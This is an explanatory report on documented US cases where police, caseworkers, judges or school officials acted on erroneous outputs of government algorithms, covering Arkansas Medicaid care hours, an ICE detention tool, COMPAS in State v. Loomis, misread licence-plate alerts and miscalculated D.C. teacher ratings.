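# United States cases in which officials acted on a government algorithm's errors without noticing them

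## What counts as a case, and how a person can miss a system's error

Public bodies in the United States use software to help make many decisions about individuals, such as which families a county investigates for child neglect, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, whether a defendant goes free before trial, and which car the police stop. The software produces a score, a match, a flag or a piece of text, and in many of these programmes an official then makes the decision. Legislators and judges often count on that official to catch the software's mistakes. In documented cases going back at least to 2009, a police officer, caseworker or judge acted on the software's output without noticing that it was wrong.

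In this report, an algorithm is any automated procedure that turns data about a case into a score, match, flag or text. This includes points tables and language models, which are software that generates text. The deciding official is the public employee or judge with authority to accept or reject the algorithm's output. An override is a decision by that official that differs from the system's recommendation.

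### Three tests and four kinds of error

An incident counts as a case here only if a public body's system gave an identifiably wrong output, an official had the authority to reject that output, and the official acted on it without noticing the error. Most complaints about government software do not meet all three conditions.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the output be identifiably wrong. A system error is an output that is wrong by the system's own purpose, so someone must be able to point to the wrong number, name or quotation and say what it should have been. A risk score, a number that ranks a person by the estimated chance of a future event such as rearrest, is not wrong merely because the event never happens. A harsh formula is not a system error either if it does what the agency wanted. This requirement excludes some of the best-known disputes about public algorithms, including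 whether risk scores treat racial groups alike. Those disputes may matter more than any single miscalculation, but without a known right answer, nobody can tell whether an official missed an error.

The errors that remain fall into four kinds, according to where the fault enters:

- Wrong input. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, database queries wrongly returned zeros, and these fed into the risk scores that child-welfare hotline staff saw, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reported.
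- A fault in code or rules. Michigan's unemployment software averaged a claimant's earnings over a whole quarter, so that weeks without work appeared to have pay, according to Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*.
- A false match, which links a person, vehicle or record to the wrong one. The federal No Fly List programme confused travellers who had similar names, toddlers among them.
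- Invented content. A language model supplies a citation to a decision that no court ever issued.

These kinds of error overlap. The Allegheny zeros began with a faulty query, which is a code error, but they reached the scoring model as bad data, and the model then ran as designed. The categories are still useful because they show where a person would have had to look to catch the error. A case file may reveal a wrong input, and rechecking a name or a face may reveal a false match, but a fault deep in the code may not show up in anything a caseworker can see.

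### Arkansas: an assessor who could not change the result

The Arkansas case fails the test of authority, although the system made errors that the people present did not notice. The state's ARChoices programme, part of the Medicaid public health insurance scheme, pays for help at home for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Calo and Citron write that before 2016, registered nurses interviewed recipients, filled out a 286-question survey and set the weekly hours of help, up to 56. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says it began setting hours in January 2016 with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. The algorithm used a person's diagnoses and survey answers to sort them into one of 23 categories, which determined their hours.

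Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received eight hours of help a day. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a laptop and told her she would now get about four. When Dobbs protested, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me."

Some of the cuts were mistakes. The vendor that turned the method into software had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced hundreds of people's hours, The Markup (2020) reported. At a federal trial in October 2016, the recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to work through the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. Fries found a mistake, and the state's lawyer admitted it. The recipients' side pointed out that nobody in the agency had caught it before the lawsuit. Fries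 conceded that the system probably had other undetected mistakes and offered no systematic way to find them.

The omission of diabetes was a mistake in carrying out the rule, but other complaints about the same system are harder to classify. For example, the algorithm gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours of care as a person with quadriplegia alone. That may be a bad rule, but it is not obviously a mistake in carrying out the rule.

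Arkansas does not count as a case because the assessor had no power to depart from the algorithm's result. Calo and Citron note that once the algorithm had placed a recipient in a category, nobody could move that person to another, even if the person's needs changed. The restriction was deliberate. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the department had given the public inadequate notice of it, and Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to setting hours. A federal Medicaid official, George Failla, ruled that out in an email reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, writing that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban answered that federal regulations do not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 the department had used an electronic assessment tool while still letting nurses set the hours.

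The federal judge in the Jacobs case barred the department from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them. Seven recipients then sued in state court, alleging that their hours had been cut by an average of 43 percent. In November 2017 the state's highest court upheld a temporary order protecting those hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state later moved to a different system, and in December 2022 three recipients whose care it had cut or ended under that system won a federal appeal, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022). The test of authority may also exclude many cases outside Arkansas. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2025 that every state uses automated eligibility determinations for home-based care, though how much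 discretion each state leaves its assessors is a separate question.

### New York: a tool that worked as the agency wanted

In New York the officials did have authority. What is missing is a system error.

Since 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and detains immigrants, has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help its officers decide whether to keep an arrested person in custody until a hearing. The program adds up points for facts such as criminal history, family ties and manner of entry into the country. At first it could produce four results: detention without bond, release on bond, release on the person's own promise to appear, or referral to a supervisor.

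The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued for the agency's data and found a sudden drop in the release rate for people the tool had rated low risk. The New York office released about 47 percent of them from 2013 to June 2017 and, according to Slate's *How Automation Bias Encourages the Use of Flawed Algorithms*, 3 percent from June 2017 to September 2019.

ICE had edited the tool. According to the detainees' complaint, as summarised by federal judge Alvin Hellerstein in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the agency removed the options of bond in 2015 and release in mid-2017. Detention without bond was then the only substantive recommendation left. NYCLU's later filing for the detainees, *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), quotes the message ICE sent its field offices on 6 June 2017 to announce the change. ICE wrote that all the tool's recommendations "will now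 be compliant" with the executive orders on immigration enforcement that President Trump had issued that year.

The lawyers also obtained the scoring table and found a second change. Ten points put a person in the high-risk category. Before June 2017, people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 received 14 points, those who had entered before 2014 received none, and those whose entry date was unknown received one. Afterwards, it appears, everyone who had entered without inspection, or whose entry date was unknown, received 14 points, which alone put them in the high-risk category.

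This was a policy choice, and in July 2017 the tool was doing what ICE had told its programmers to make it do. The change in points cannot explain the fall in releases, because the 47 and 3 percent figures both cover people whom the tool still rated low risk. The remaining explanations are the missing release recommendation and the office's own practice, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. The complaint alleged that the New York office had adopted a blanket no-release policy at about the same time, which ICE denied. Hellerstein granted an injunction in spring 2020 and in July called it a "compelling" inference that a change in ICE's practices explained the detention figures.

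Officers who followed the tool's recommendations may simply have been following orders, because their superiors had just rewritten the recommendations to match those orders. Slate's headline instead attributes the episode to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, and officers could still override the tool. But later events also suggest that officers were following orders. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* describes a settlement that required officers to document an assessment of each individual. Yet the detainees' lawyers maintained, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office released one person and offered bond to none.

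### Why courts trust discretion: State v. Loomis

The federal Medicaid official saw professional discretion as a flaw in a method, but courts more often see it as what makes a method acceptable. The hope is that software supplies accuracy and consistency while a person catches its errors and attends to the individual. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) traces this hope through 41 policy documents.

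In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw), a case about the use of risk scores in sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report given to the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS scored Loomis from one to ten on pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and rated him high risk on all three. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reported that the judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

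Loomis objected that the vendor, Northpointe, kept the weighting of the factors secret, so nobody could check the scores. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may consider a score, but not to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report that contains COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the weighting is secret and that the scores describe groups and not individuals.

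The justices who set these limits wrote that they expected judges to exercise the same kind of discretion as corrections staff. The state's corrections department had predicted that its staff would disagree with such a tool in about 10 percent of cases, and encouraged them to override it when they did.

The expected 10 percent covers only cases with mitigating or aggravating circumstances "to which the assessment is not sensitive", meaning facts the tool never took in. It does not cover cases where a fact inside the tool is wrong or the program has added the facts up wrongly. To catch wrong facts, the court relied on the defendant, who could read the 21 questions and answers printed in the report and dispute them. It had nobody to check the arithmetic. One concurring justice wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem", recalling that the justices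 had asked both sides how the program worked and had got few answers.

Loomis's sentence does not count as a missed error, because nobody showed that his scores were wrong. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them. A judge may well sincerely believe that, but there is no way to test it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists and computer scientists have found two opposite tendencies in how people use advice from machines. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe one of these, automation bias, as following a tool's recommendation without noticing or considering available information that would show it to be wrong. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot relies on cockpit warnings and stops checking for problems. In a commission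 error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking in the evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test because the software advised one.

Public records probably over-represent commission errors, because a person who is wrongly arrested has a reason to sue and a lawyer to uncover the facts. When officials do not investigate a child's case because its score was wrongly low, the error may never be recorded.

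Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, even when the tool is on average more accurate than the person. Seeing the same mistake repeatedly strengthens this tendency, and giving users some control over the output weakens it. Automation bias has different causes. Studies link it to complex tasks, time pressure, and users' experience and confidence in their own judgement, while having to answer to others for the decision reduces it. A remedy for one can therefore worsen the other. For example, showing staff repeated failures might stop them from trusting the tool blindly but lead them to discard good scores.

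The kind of task may indicate which tendency will dominate. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a true answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Checking whether a car's plate is the stolen one is a task of that type. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong and users know it. An example is predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date.

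### What the official could have seen

An official who acted on a system's error showed automation bias only if evidence of the error was available to them. This is easy to forget once everyone knows the output was wrong.

A judge could detect some errors in a COMPAS report like the one in Loomis's file, but not others. If a programmer had entered one of the secret weights incorrectly, the judge would see only three bars of plausible length, and no amount of care would reveal the error. But if the printed answers listed twelve earlier arrests and the criminal record in the same file listed two, the judge could find the error by comparing them. The record is an independent check, meaning evidence about the case that does not depend on the system's output. Both situations meet the test of an official who acted without detecting the error, but only the one with the contradictory record can be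 automation bias.

An official who sees an error and goes ahead anyway has not missed it. In Idaho, a whole agency came close to doing this when it used a budget tool to set home-care support for disabled people. According to Calo and Citron, a federal court found in 2016 that the agency had adopted the tool knowing that up to 15 percent of recipients would not get adequate funding. The agency also knew that the tool needed recalculating and did not do it, so closer attention from caseworkers would not have helped.

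These distinctions are not always clear. Evidence of an error may be in another database, or an official may be able to find it in an hour but not in two minutes. A technical team may also know of a fault for months while caseworkers who do not know of it go on using the scores. In that case, the agency ignored an error that its caseworkers missed.

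## A misread licence plate and a stop at gunpoint in San Francisco, 2009

On the night of 30 March 2009, a San Francisco police sergeant stopped at a red light behind a car that a camera had flagged as stolen. The camera's software had misread one character of the licence plate. The sergeant could have found the mistake by reading the whole plate, but he read only part of it. Soon afterwards, he and other officers held the driver, Denise Green, at gunpoint on her knees.

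### How a plate reader produces an alert

An automated licence plate reader is a camera with software that converts photographs of passing plates into text. Police mount the cameras on patrol cars, poles and trailers. The software compares each plate with a "hot list" of plates that police are looking for and alerts officers to any match. Los Angeles police use three such lists, which cover stolen cars, vehicles connected to crimes, and missing people, according to the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. A vehicle stays on the state's list until someone finds it and the agency that entered it takes it off.

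Most misreadings do no harm, because a misread plate triggers an alert only if the wrong string matches a wanted vehicle's plate. Green's plate was 5SOW350, but the plate reader misread the 3 as a 7, and 5SOW750 was on the list.

### From the camera to the stop

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), Judge William Sessions traced the alert from officer to officer. He was writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

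Officers Alberto Esparza and Robert Pedersen were in the patrol car that carried the plate reader. The system showed them a photograph of the plate, but it was about 11.15 at night and the picture was too blurry to read. Esparza could not see the plate itself either. The two already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert in case someone nearby could act on it. Esparza read out the full number the machine had produced, described the car as a dark Lexus, and asked the dispatcher whether that number was wanted. He did not say whether he had checked the plate by eye.

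The dispatcher looked up 5SOW750 and answered that it was wanted, and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim, patrolling nearby, had been listening to the radio traffic when Green's burgundy 1992 Lexus passed him. He saw that the first three characters of her plate matched. He asked Esparza to describe the car again, and Esparza said it was a dark burgundy Lexus. Kim decided on a "high-risk" stop, the kind in which several officers typically handcuff a suspect at gunpoint, and followed Green while he waited for help. Nothing blocked his view of her plate at any point, including at the red light. He later admitted that if he had read the whole number, he would have had no grounds to stop her.

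Green, a 47-year-old Black woman with no criminal record, pulled over at once. At least four officers drew their weapons, one of them a shotgun. Kim handcuffed her on her knees, and officers searched her and the car. Kim checked her full plate number only after they had found nothing. The plate belonged to a burgundy Lexus registered to Green, which nobody had reported stolen. Green estimated that the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, but the city said it was much shorter.

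### Why the checks failed

The department knew that its licence plate readers made mistakes. It trained officers that an alert alone did not justify a stop, and told them to first check by eye that the plate matched the alert and confirm with the database that the number was wanted.

Esparza took the second step, the database check, but it could not have caught the misread plate. The dispatcher looked up the number that the machine had produced, and the machine had raised the alert because that number was on the list. Any misread plate that triggers an alert will pass this check unless the list has changed in the meantime. The check can catch outdated entries, but catching misread characters requires reading the plate itself, which everybody skipped.

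The dispatcher's answer contained one piece of independent evidence: the wanted plate belonged to a truck of another make and colour. Kim knew this. The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch suggested a further crime, since a thief might have moved the truck's plates to the Lexus. This is plausible. In two months of 2025, Los Angeles police recovered 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. But reading the plate would have settled that question too, because the truck's plate number was 5SOW750 and the number on Green's car was 5SOW350.

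Kim assumed that Esparza had already read the plate. Sessions did not say whether Esparza expected the officer who made the stop to read it. Department practice required the check but did not assign it to either officer, and in court the two sides still disagreed about whose job it had been. Esparza knew that the photograph was illegible, but Kim heard a complete seven-character number over the radio, with nothing to suggest doubt. An officer who had both seen the blurred photograph and made the stop would at least have known that nobody had read the plate.

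This makes it hard to say how much of the mistake was automation bias. The evidence was in plain view and Kim acted without taking it in, which fits the definition of a commission error. But he heard the machine's output from a colleague, and he may have been trusting the colleague rather than the machine. Ignorance of the machine's faults does not explain the mistake, because Kim testified that officers normally double-check an alert where practicable.

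### What the courts decided

Green sued the city, the police department and Kim. In 2011 a trial judge ruled for the defendants without a trial, calling Kim's belief that Esparza had confirmed the plate a "good faith, reasonable mistake". The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in May 2014.

The city did not dispute that an unconfirmed alert falls short of reasonable suspicion, the legal minimum for a stop. The remaining question was whether Kim could rely on Esparza. Police may generally rely on what other officers tell them, and Sessions wrote that if Esparza had checked the plate and got it wrong, Kim would have been entitled to believe him. But Esparza had not said anything to Kim about checking it. A jury could find it unreasonable to treat that silence as confirmation, especially when the vehicle did not match and Kim had had time to look.

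The court applied its earlier rule that guns and handcuffs usually go beyond what a brief investigative stop allows. The rule has exceptions for when a suspect resists or may flee, when police have information that the suspect is armed, and when a violent crime has just happened or is about to. None applied to Green, who obeyed every order. A jury could therefore find that the police had arrested her without sufficient cause and had used excessive force. The court also refused, at that stage, to grant Kim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate clearly established rights.

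The court turned down Green's own request for a ruling in her favour and sent the disputed facts to a jury, without finding that Kim had broken the law. San Francisco eventually paid Green $495,000, according to Gowri Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Her lawyer told the ABA Journal that Green had needed counselling and had missed several weeks of work as a city transit driver (*City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*).

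### Misread characters

Other police departments have repeated San Francisco's mistake with newer cameras. In July 2023, police in Española, New Mexico, detained Jaclynn Gonzales at gunpoint and put her 12-year-old sister in a patrol car after a plate reader misread a 2 as a 7. Carscoops reported that in February 2026 an officer in Sherwood, Arkansas, failed to notice that a plate differed from the one in an alert, and police handcuffed a couple whose six-week-old baby was in the back seat. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) quotes one officer as saying of the cameras, "I'm not gonna say they're completely perfect." The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers.

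A similar stop in Toledo, Ohio, may not have involved an unnoticed error. In April 2024 a camera read a 7 as a 2 on the licence plate of Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge Ram. Police ordered him out at gunpoint and set a dog on him, and he spent several hours in a cell after hospital treatment, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*. In that account, the police discovered the misreading only afterwards, and the charges were dropped. But Upchurch's lawsuit alleges that Officer Adrian Wilson read the plate to a dispatcher before the stop, learned that it was not the stolen vehicle's number, and called for backup anyway, as Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported. It also alleges that Toledo's rules required officers to compare the plate with the alert by eye. If that is true, the officer knew about the error and ignored it. Upchurch received $35,000 in a settlement, according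 to da Costa in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

In a similar case in Gunnison, Colorado, an officer stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint although a dispatcher had twice confirmed that their car was not stolen, according to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint after Flock camera misread* (2026). If these accounts are right, a rule requiring officers to check would not have prevented either stop.

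### Correct characters, wrong vehicle

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and her family, including children, at gunpoint and made them lie face down. Nayar writes that Gilliam's SUV had the same plate number as a stolen vehicle, but that the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with Montana plates and Gilliam's plates were from Colorado. The Institute for Justice lists the Aurora stop as a case of a misread plate. Nayar more specifically attributes the error to the plate's state, not its characters. She also cites a study in which plate readers got the state wrong on one plate in ten.

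Comparing the characters on the plate with those in the alert would have spared Green, but in Aurora they matched exactly, so the same check would have seemed to confirm the alert against Gilliam. The error was clear from the vehicle, since Gilliam's was an SUV and the alert was for a motorcycle. Aurora paid $1.9 million to settle her lawsuit.

A 2026 case in Plymouth, Minnesota, falls between the two types. Police there surrounded a car reviewer in a borrowed Range Rover (Hoggard, 2026, *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*). Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes the reviewer's explanation of the match. The stolen New Jersey plates read 34 03 DTM and the Range Rover's read 34 10 DTM, with the middle digits in smaller type. Whoever entered the stolen plates left out the small digits, and the camera's software missed them on the Range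 Rover, so both became 34 DTM. An officer looking at the car would have seen a 10 that was missing from the alert and had to decide whether it mattered.

Sometimes the plate, state and vehicle all match, but the list is out of date. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in one week because an alert wrongly tied her car to a Milwaukee homicide. Milwaukee police said that a staff member should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. Reading her plate more carefully would not have revealed the error, so the officers would have had to ask the agency that entered the alert.

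### How often the readers are wrong

The Institute for Justice found 27 wrongful stops or arrests linked to fixed cameras between 2018 and July 2026, and has since added more. It attributes about a third of the 27 to machine errors and the rest to people who entered wrong data or misinterpreted what the system showed. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns before they realised the mistake. The institute worked from news reports and court records, which are more likely to cover dramatic stops, so these proportions may not hold for all errors. The count also excludes stops linked to cameras on patrol cars, like the one that misread Green's plate.

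Police in Roseville, California, examined 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 71 percent came from misread plates, Carscoops (2026) reported. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, provided the cameras and has claimed accuracy of 93 to 99 percent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

Both figures can be true, because the company counts all plates and Roseville counted only alerts. When very few cars are wanted, even an accurate reader can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a million cars pass a camera that reads 93 percent of plates correctly, and 100 of the cars are wanted. The camera will correctly flag about 93 of them, but it will also misread about 70,000 plates. If one in 300 of those misreads matches a plate on the hot list, the camera will also produce about 233 false alerts, which is 71 percent of all its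 alerts. The numbers of wanted cars and chance matches are invented.

Roseville's figure does not show how often its officers acted on a misreading. The Roseville Police Department says an alert is never the sole justification for a stop, and it has kept the system, citing its value in solving crimes. The cameras also failed to flag some wanted vehicles, which left officers with no alert to check.

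In August and September 2025, Los Angeles officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches but later learned that the vehicles were not stolen. Press reports have confused these alerts with camera misreads. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* relayed a report that compared the 161 alerts with 337 recovered vehicles, calculated a camera error rate of 32.3 percent, and said that police pulled over an innocent driver in every one of the 161 cases. The inspector general's review does not support the error rate, because the cameras had read the plates correctly, and it did not say that all 161 alerts led to stops. It cited delays in updating records as one cause of the alerts. The cameras were in-car models made by Axon, not Flock.

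Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has blamed false alerts mainly on the FBI's national crime database, which he called "archaic". Problems with the database could explain alerts based on stolen-car records that nobody has cleared, but not a 7 read as a 2. Internal emails show that Flock's engineers worked on recurring accuracy problems in Roseville.

### Rules on reading the plate

In August 2010, the International Association of Chiefs of Police published a model policy under which officers were to compare the plate with the alert by eye before any stop, but to check the database only "when circumstances allow". Under the looser Los Angeles policy, staff "shall attempt to verify" records before an investigative stop.

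A licence plate is easier to verify than a face, which was falsely matched in later wrongful arrests, because two people who read the same seven characters will normally agree on them. It is still hard to tell how often officers check. The Los Angeles system records "no action taken" whenever an officer makes no selection, and the inspector general could not reliably establish what officers had done in response to alerts. Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the Institute for Justice found that regularly publishes such errors. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the stops prompted by a Flock alert. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that Los Angeles later let its own Flock contract expire. Police in Gunnison apologised to the family and stopped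 responding to Flock alerts.

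## Miscalculated teacher ratings in Washington, D.C., 2013

After the 2012–13 school year, a contractor calculated scores for several hundred teachers in Washington, D.C. A programming error made some of the scores wrong, and school officials had no simple way to check them. The school system gave 44 teachers the wrong rating and dismissed one of them before the contractor found the error and reported it.

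### How test results became a rating

D.C. Public Schools introduced the IMPACT teacher evaluation system in 2009, under Chancellor Michelle Rhee. Teachers with high ratings could receive bonuses of up to $25,000, and those with low ratings could be dismissed. A teacher's individual score included results from the city's standardised test only if the students had taken the test in two successive years, so only English teachers in grades four to ten and maths teachers in grades four to eight could be scored this way.

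DC Public Schools' 2012–13 guidebook, *IMPACT*, divided these teachers' scores into four parts. The value-added score, an estimate of how much the teacher had raised students' test results, made up 35 percent, down from 50 percent the year before. Classroom observations by principals and visiting expert teachers made up 40 percent, other assessments of the students 15 percent, and the teacher's contribution to the school community 10 percent.

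The guidebook explains how Mathematica Policy Research, a research firm under contract to the district, calculated a teacher's value added. The firm predicted the class's average test score from the students' earlier results and from facts such as poverty, disability and attendance, then subtracted the prediction from the actual average. If the prediction was 60 on a scale of 0 to 99 and the class averaged 65, the teacher had added 5 points. The difference was then converted to a score between 1.0 and 4.0.

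The predictions came from a regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how strongly each fact about a student is associated with their later score. Mathematica's *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year* (Isenberg and Walsh 2014) gives the estimates. In maths in grades four and five, each extra point on the previous year's maths test raised a student's predicted score by 0.77 points, while changing schools during the year lowered it by 1.66. The regression estimated teachers' contributions at the same time as these associations, so the guidebook's subtraction is a simplification.

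Mathematica then pulled uncertain estimates towards the average to make teachers with few students less likely to get extreme scores by chance. It multiplied each estimate by roughly σ²/(σ² + s²), where σ is the spread of true effects among teachers and s is the standard error of that teacher's estimate. When σ and s are equal, the formula halves the estimate.

Mathematica was trying to measure small differences between teachers. In reading, the standard deviation of teachers' effects averaged 1.9 points on the 0-to-99 scale, so a one-point error in a class's predicted average would have been about half as large as the typical spread between teachers.

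### A small error near a cut-off

The district calculated the total by multiplying each component's score by its percentage weight and adding the results, which gave a number between 100 and 400. It then subtracted points for lapses such as unexcused absences. According to DC Public Schools' *Key Changes to IMPACT for 2012-2013*, the district rated a teacher ineffective below 200 points, minimally effective from 200, developing from 250, effective from 300 and highly effective from 350. A single ineffective rating made a teacher "subject to separation", or dismissal, while a minimally effective teacher had a second year to improve.

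The following example is invented, but uses the real weights and cut-offs. The only error is 0.2 in the value-added score.

| Component | Weight | Correct score | Correct points | Score with error | Points with error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classroom observations | 40 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.0 | 80 |
| Value added | 35 | 2.0 | 70 | 1.8 | 63 |
| Other assessments | 15 | 2.0 | 30 | 2.0 | 30 |
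| School community | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | | 205 | | 198 |

A teacher who should have 205 points is minimally effective and, in a first year at that level, keeps the job. If an error lowers the score to 198, the teacher is rated ineffective and faces dismissal. The same seven-point error would not change the rating of a teacher who should have 230 points.

### The error and the 44 teachers

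On Friday 20 December 2013, Jason Kamras, the district's head of personnel, emailed the Washington Teachers' Union that Mathematica had "recently found a small technical error" in the value-added scores. HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* reproduces the email. The district made the error public the following Monday. *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed-Up DC IMPACT Ratings* (Hess, 2013) quotes another email, in which Kamras called it "a programming error" by the vendor and wrote, "We (DCPS) made no mistakes."

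Neither description identifies the step that went wrong. Mathematica had made nine changes to its model that year, such as adding teachers of grades nine and ten and accounting for the mix of students in each classroom. So some of the code must have been new, but there is no evidence that the error was in the new code. Isenberg and Walsh's report on the model is dated 17 January 2014, less than a month after the disclosure. Its main text explains the method equation by equation but does not mention the error.

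Half of the 44 wrong ratings were too high and half were too low. Nick Anderson reported in the Washington Post (reprinted by FOCUS, a charter-school group, 2014) that corrections moved three of the 22 underrated teachers up to highly effective, 12 to effective, six to developing and one to minimally effective. The district had dismissed the teacher who moved up to minimally effective.

The figure of 44 appears to count only teachers whose rating changed. An error that moved a teacher from 240 points to 233 would have made the score wrong without changing the rating, so the number of wrong scores may well have been larger than 44. The union's president, Elizabeth Davis, asked the district how many scores the error had affected, according to *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013).

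News reports also disagree about how many teachers had value-added scores. Anderson reported about 470 and wrote that the 44 were "nearly 10 percent" of them. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*, gave 440. The higher figure is more likely to be right because 44 out of 470 is 9.4 percent, which fits "nearly 10 percent." A district spokeswoman had rounded the share to 10 percent, and calculating the total from that rounded share gives 440. Mathematica's published counts can't confirm either figure because they include teachers at charter schools.

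### What school officials could see

The district had the authority to reject a score. Davis complained, in Labor Notes' *D.C. Teacher Evaluation Errors Burn Teachers and Students*, that a city law gave the chancellor control over teacher evaluations. But officials had no way to tell which scores to reject.

For each teacher, Mathematica sent the district an estimate in test points, a percentile rank and the converted score. A wrong score looked the same as a correct one. The error would not have shown up in the average score either, because Mathematica centred the results so that the average teacher in the district received 3.0. If an error raised some teachers' scores, the centring lowered others to keep the average at 3.0. This may also help explain why some of the wrong ratings were too high and others too low.

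To check one teacher's score, someone would have needed test results and background data for students across the city, and the ability to run the regression. The guidebook told teachers that they could not do the calculation themselves. The district had supplied much of the data, so it could in principle have paid a second team to write a separate program and compare the results. This would have checked the code independently, but it would have been expensive.

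The district had other checks. Teachers confirmed which students they had taught and for how much of the time, and principals verified the lists, which could catch incorrect inputs. Outside economists, including Eric Hanushek of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, reviewed the methodology, which could catch flaws in the model's design. Neither check would reveal whether the program departed from that design.

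Classroom observations were the closest thing officials had to independent evidence of a miscalculation. An official might have suspected an error if observers thought highly of a teacher whose value-added score was very low. But the district used value-added scores because it expected them to capture things that observers missed, so a disagreement could equally mean that the system was working. It could also mean that the observers had been generous or that the class had had a bad year.

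The district had earlier fired Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent observation ratings, after a low value-added score outweighed them, Education Week (2012) reported, citing a Washington Post investigation. More than half of her students had come from another elementary school. Education Week had previously raised the possibility that some students in the city arrived with falsely high scores from the year before, which would make the model's predictions for them too high under their next teacher. If that happened to Wysocki, the regression ran correctly but used inflated scores. This report does not count her dismissal as a case because the inflation remained a suspicion.

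The weakness in 2013 was that the district used a number to decide a dismissal when only the firm that produced it could check it. Calling the error automation bias would be a stretch, because officials had no clear evidence of it to overlook. Hess, an education policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that district and state leaders elsewhere often told him, in effect, that "the experts will take care of that technical stuff".

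### Corrections and the argument over the method

Mathematica recalculated the scores. The district raised the 22 ratings that had been too low, promised three teachers bonuses of $15,000 each, and offered the dismissed teacher reinstatement and back pay. "We will make the teacher completely whole," Kamras told the Washington Post. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group that defended IMPACT, acknowledged in *The value-add of value-add* that the teacher might have been looking for work since the summer.

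The district left the other 22 ratings too high. Kamras's email said that teachers whose scores should have fallen would be "held harmless" and would not learn of the recalculation. From then on, the district knowingly kept these errors, although it is hard to object to sparing people a penalty for someone else's mistake. Davis argued that the public deserved to know which teachers had stayed or received rewards because of the errors.

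Kamras also announced a separate correction, unrelated to Mathematica's code, which some accounts confused with the programming error. Under a policy it had not clearly communicated to teachers, the district had weighted principals' observations at 60 percent and visiting experts' at 40 percent. It recalculated the observation scores with equal weights for teachers whose scores had been lowered by the unequal ones.

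Kamras said that the effect of the programming error was "small" but that any error was unacceptable, and he put the teachers affected at about 1 percent of the workforce. That percentage is accurate, but it understates the problem because roughly 3,500 of the district's 4,000 teachers had no value-added score. Among those who had one, the error changed nearly one rating in ten.

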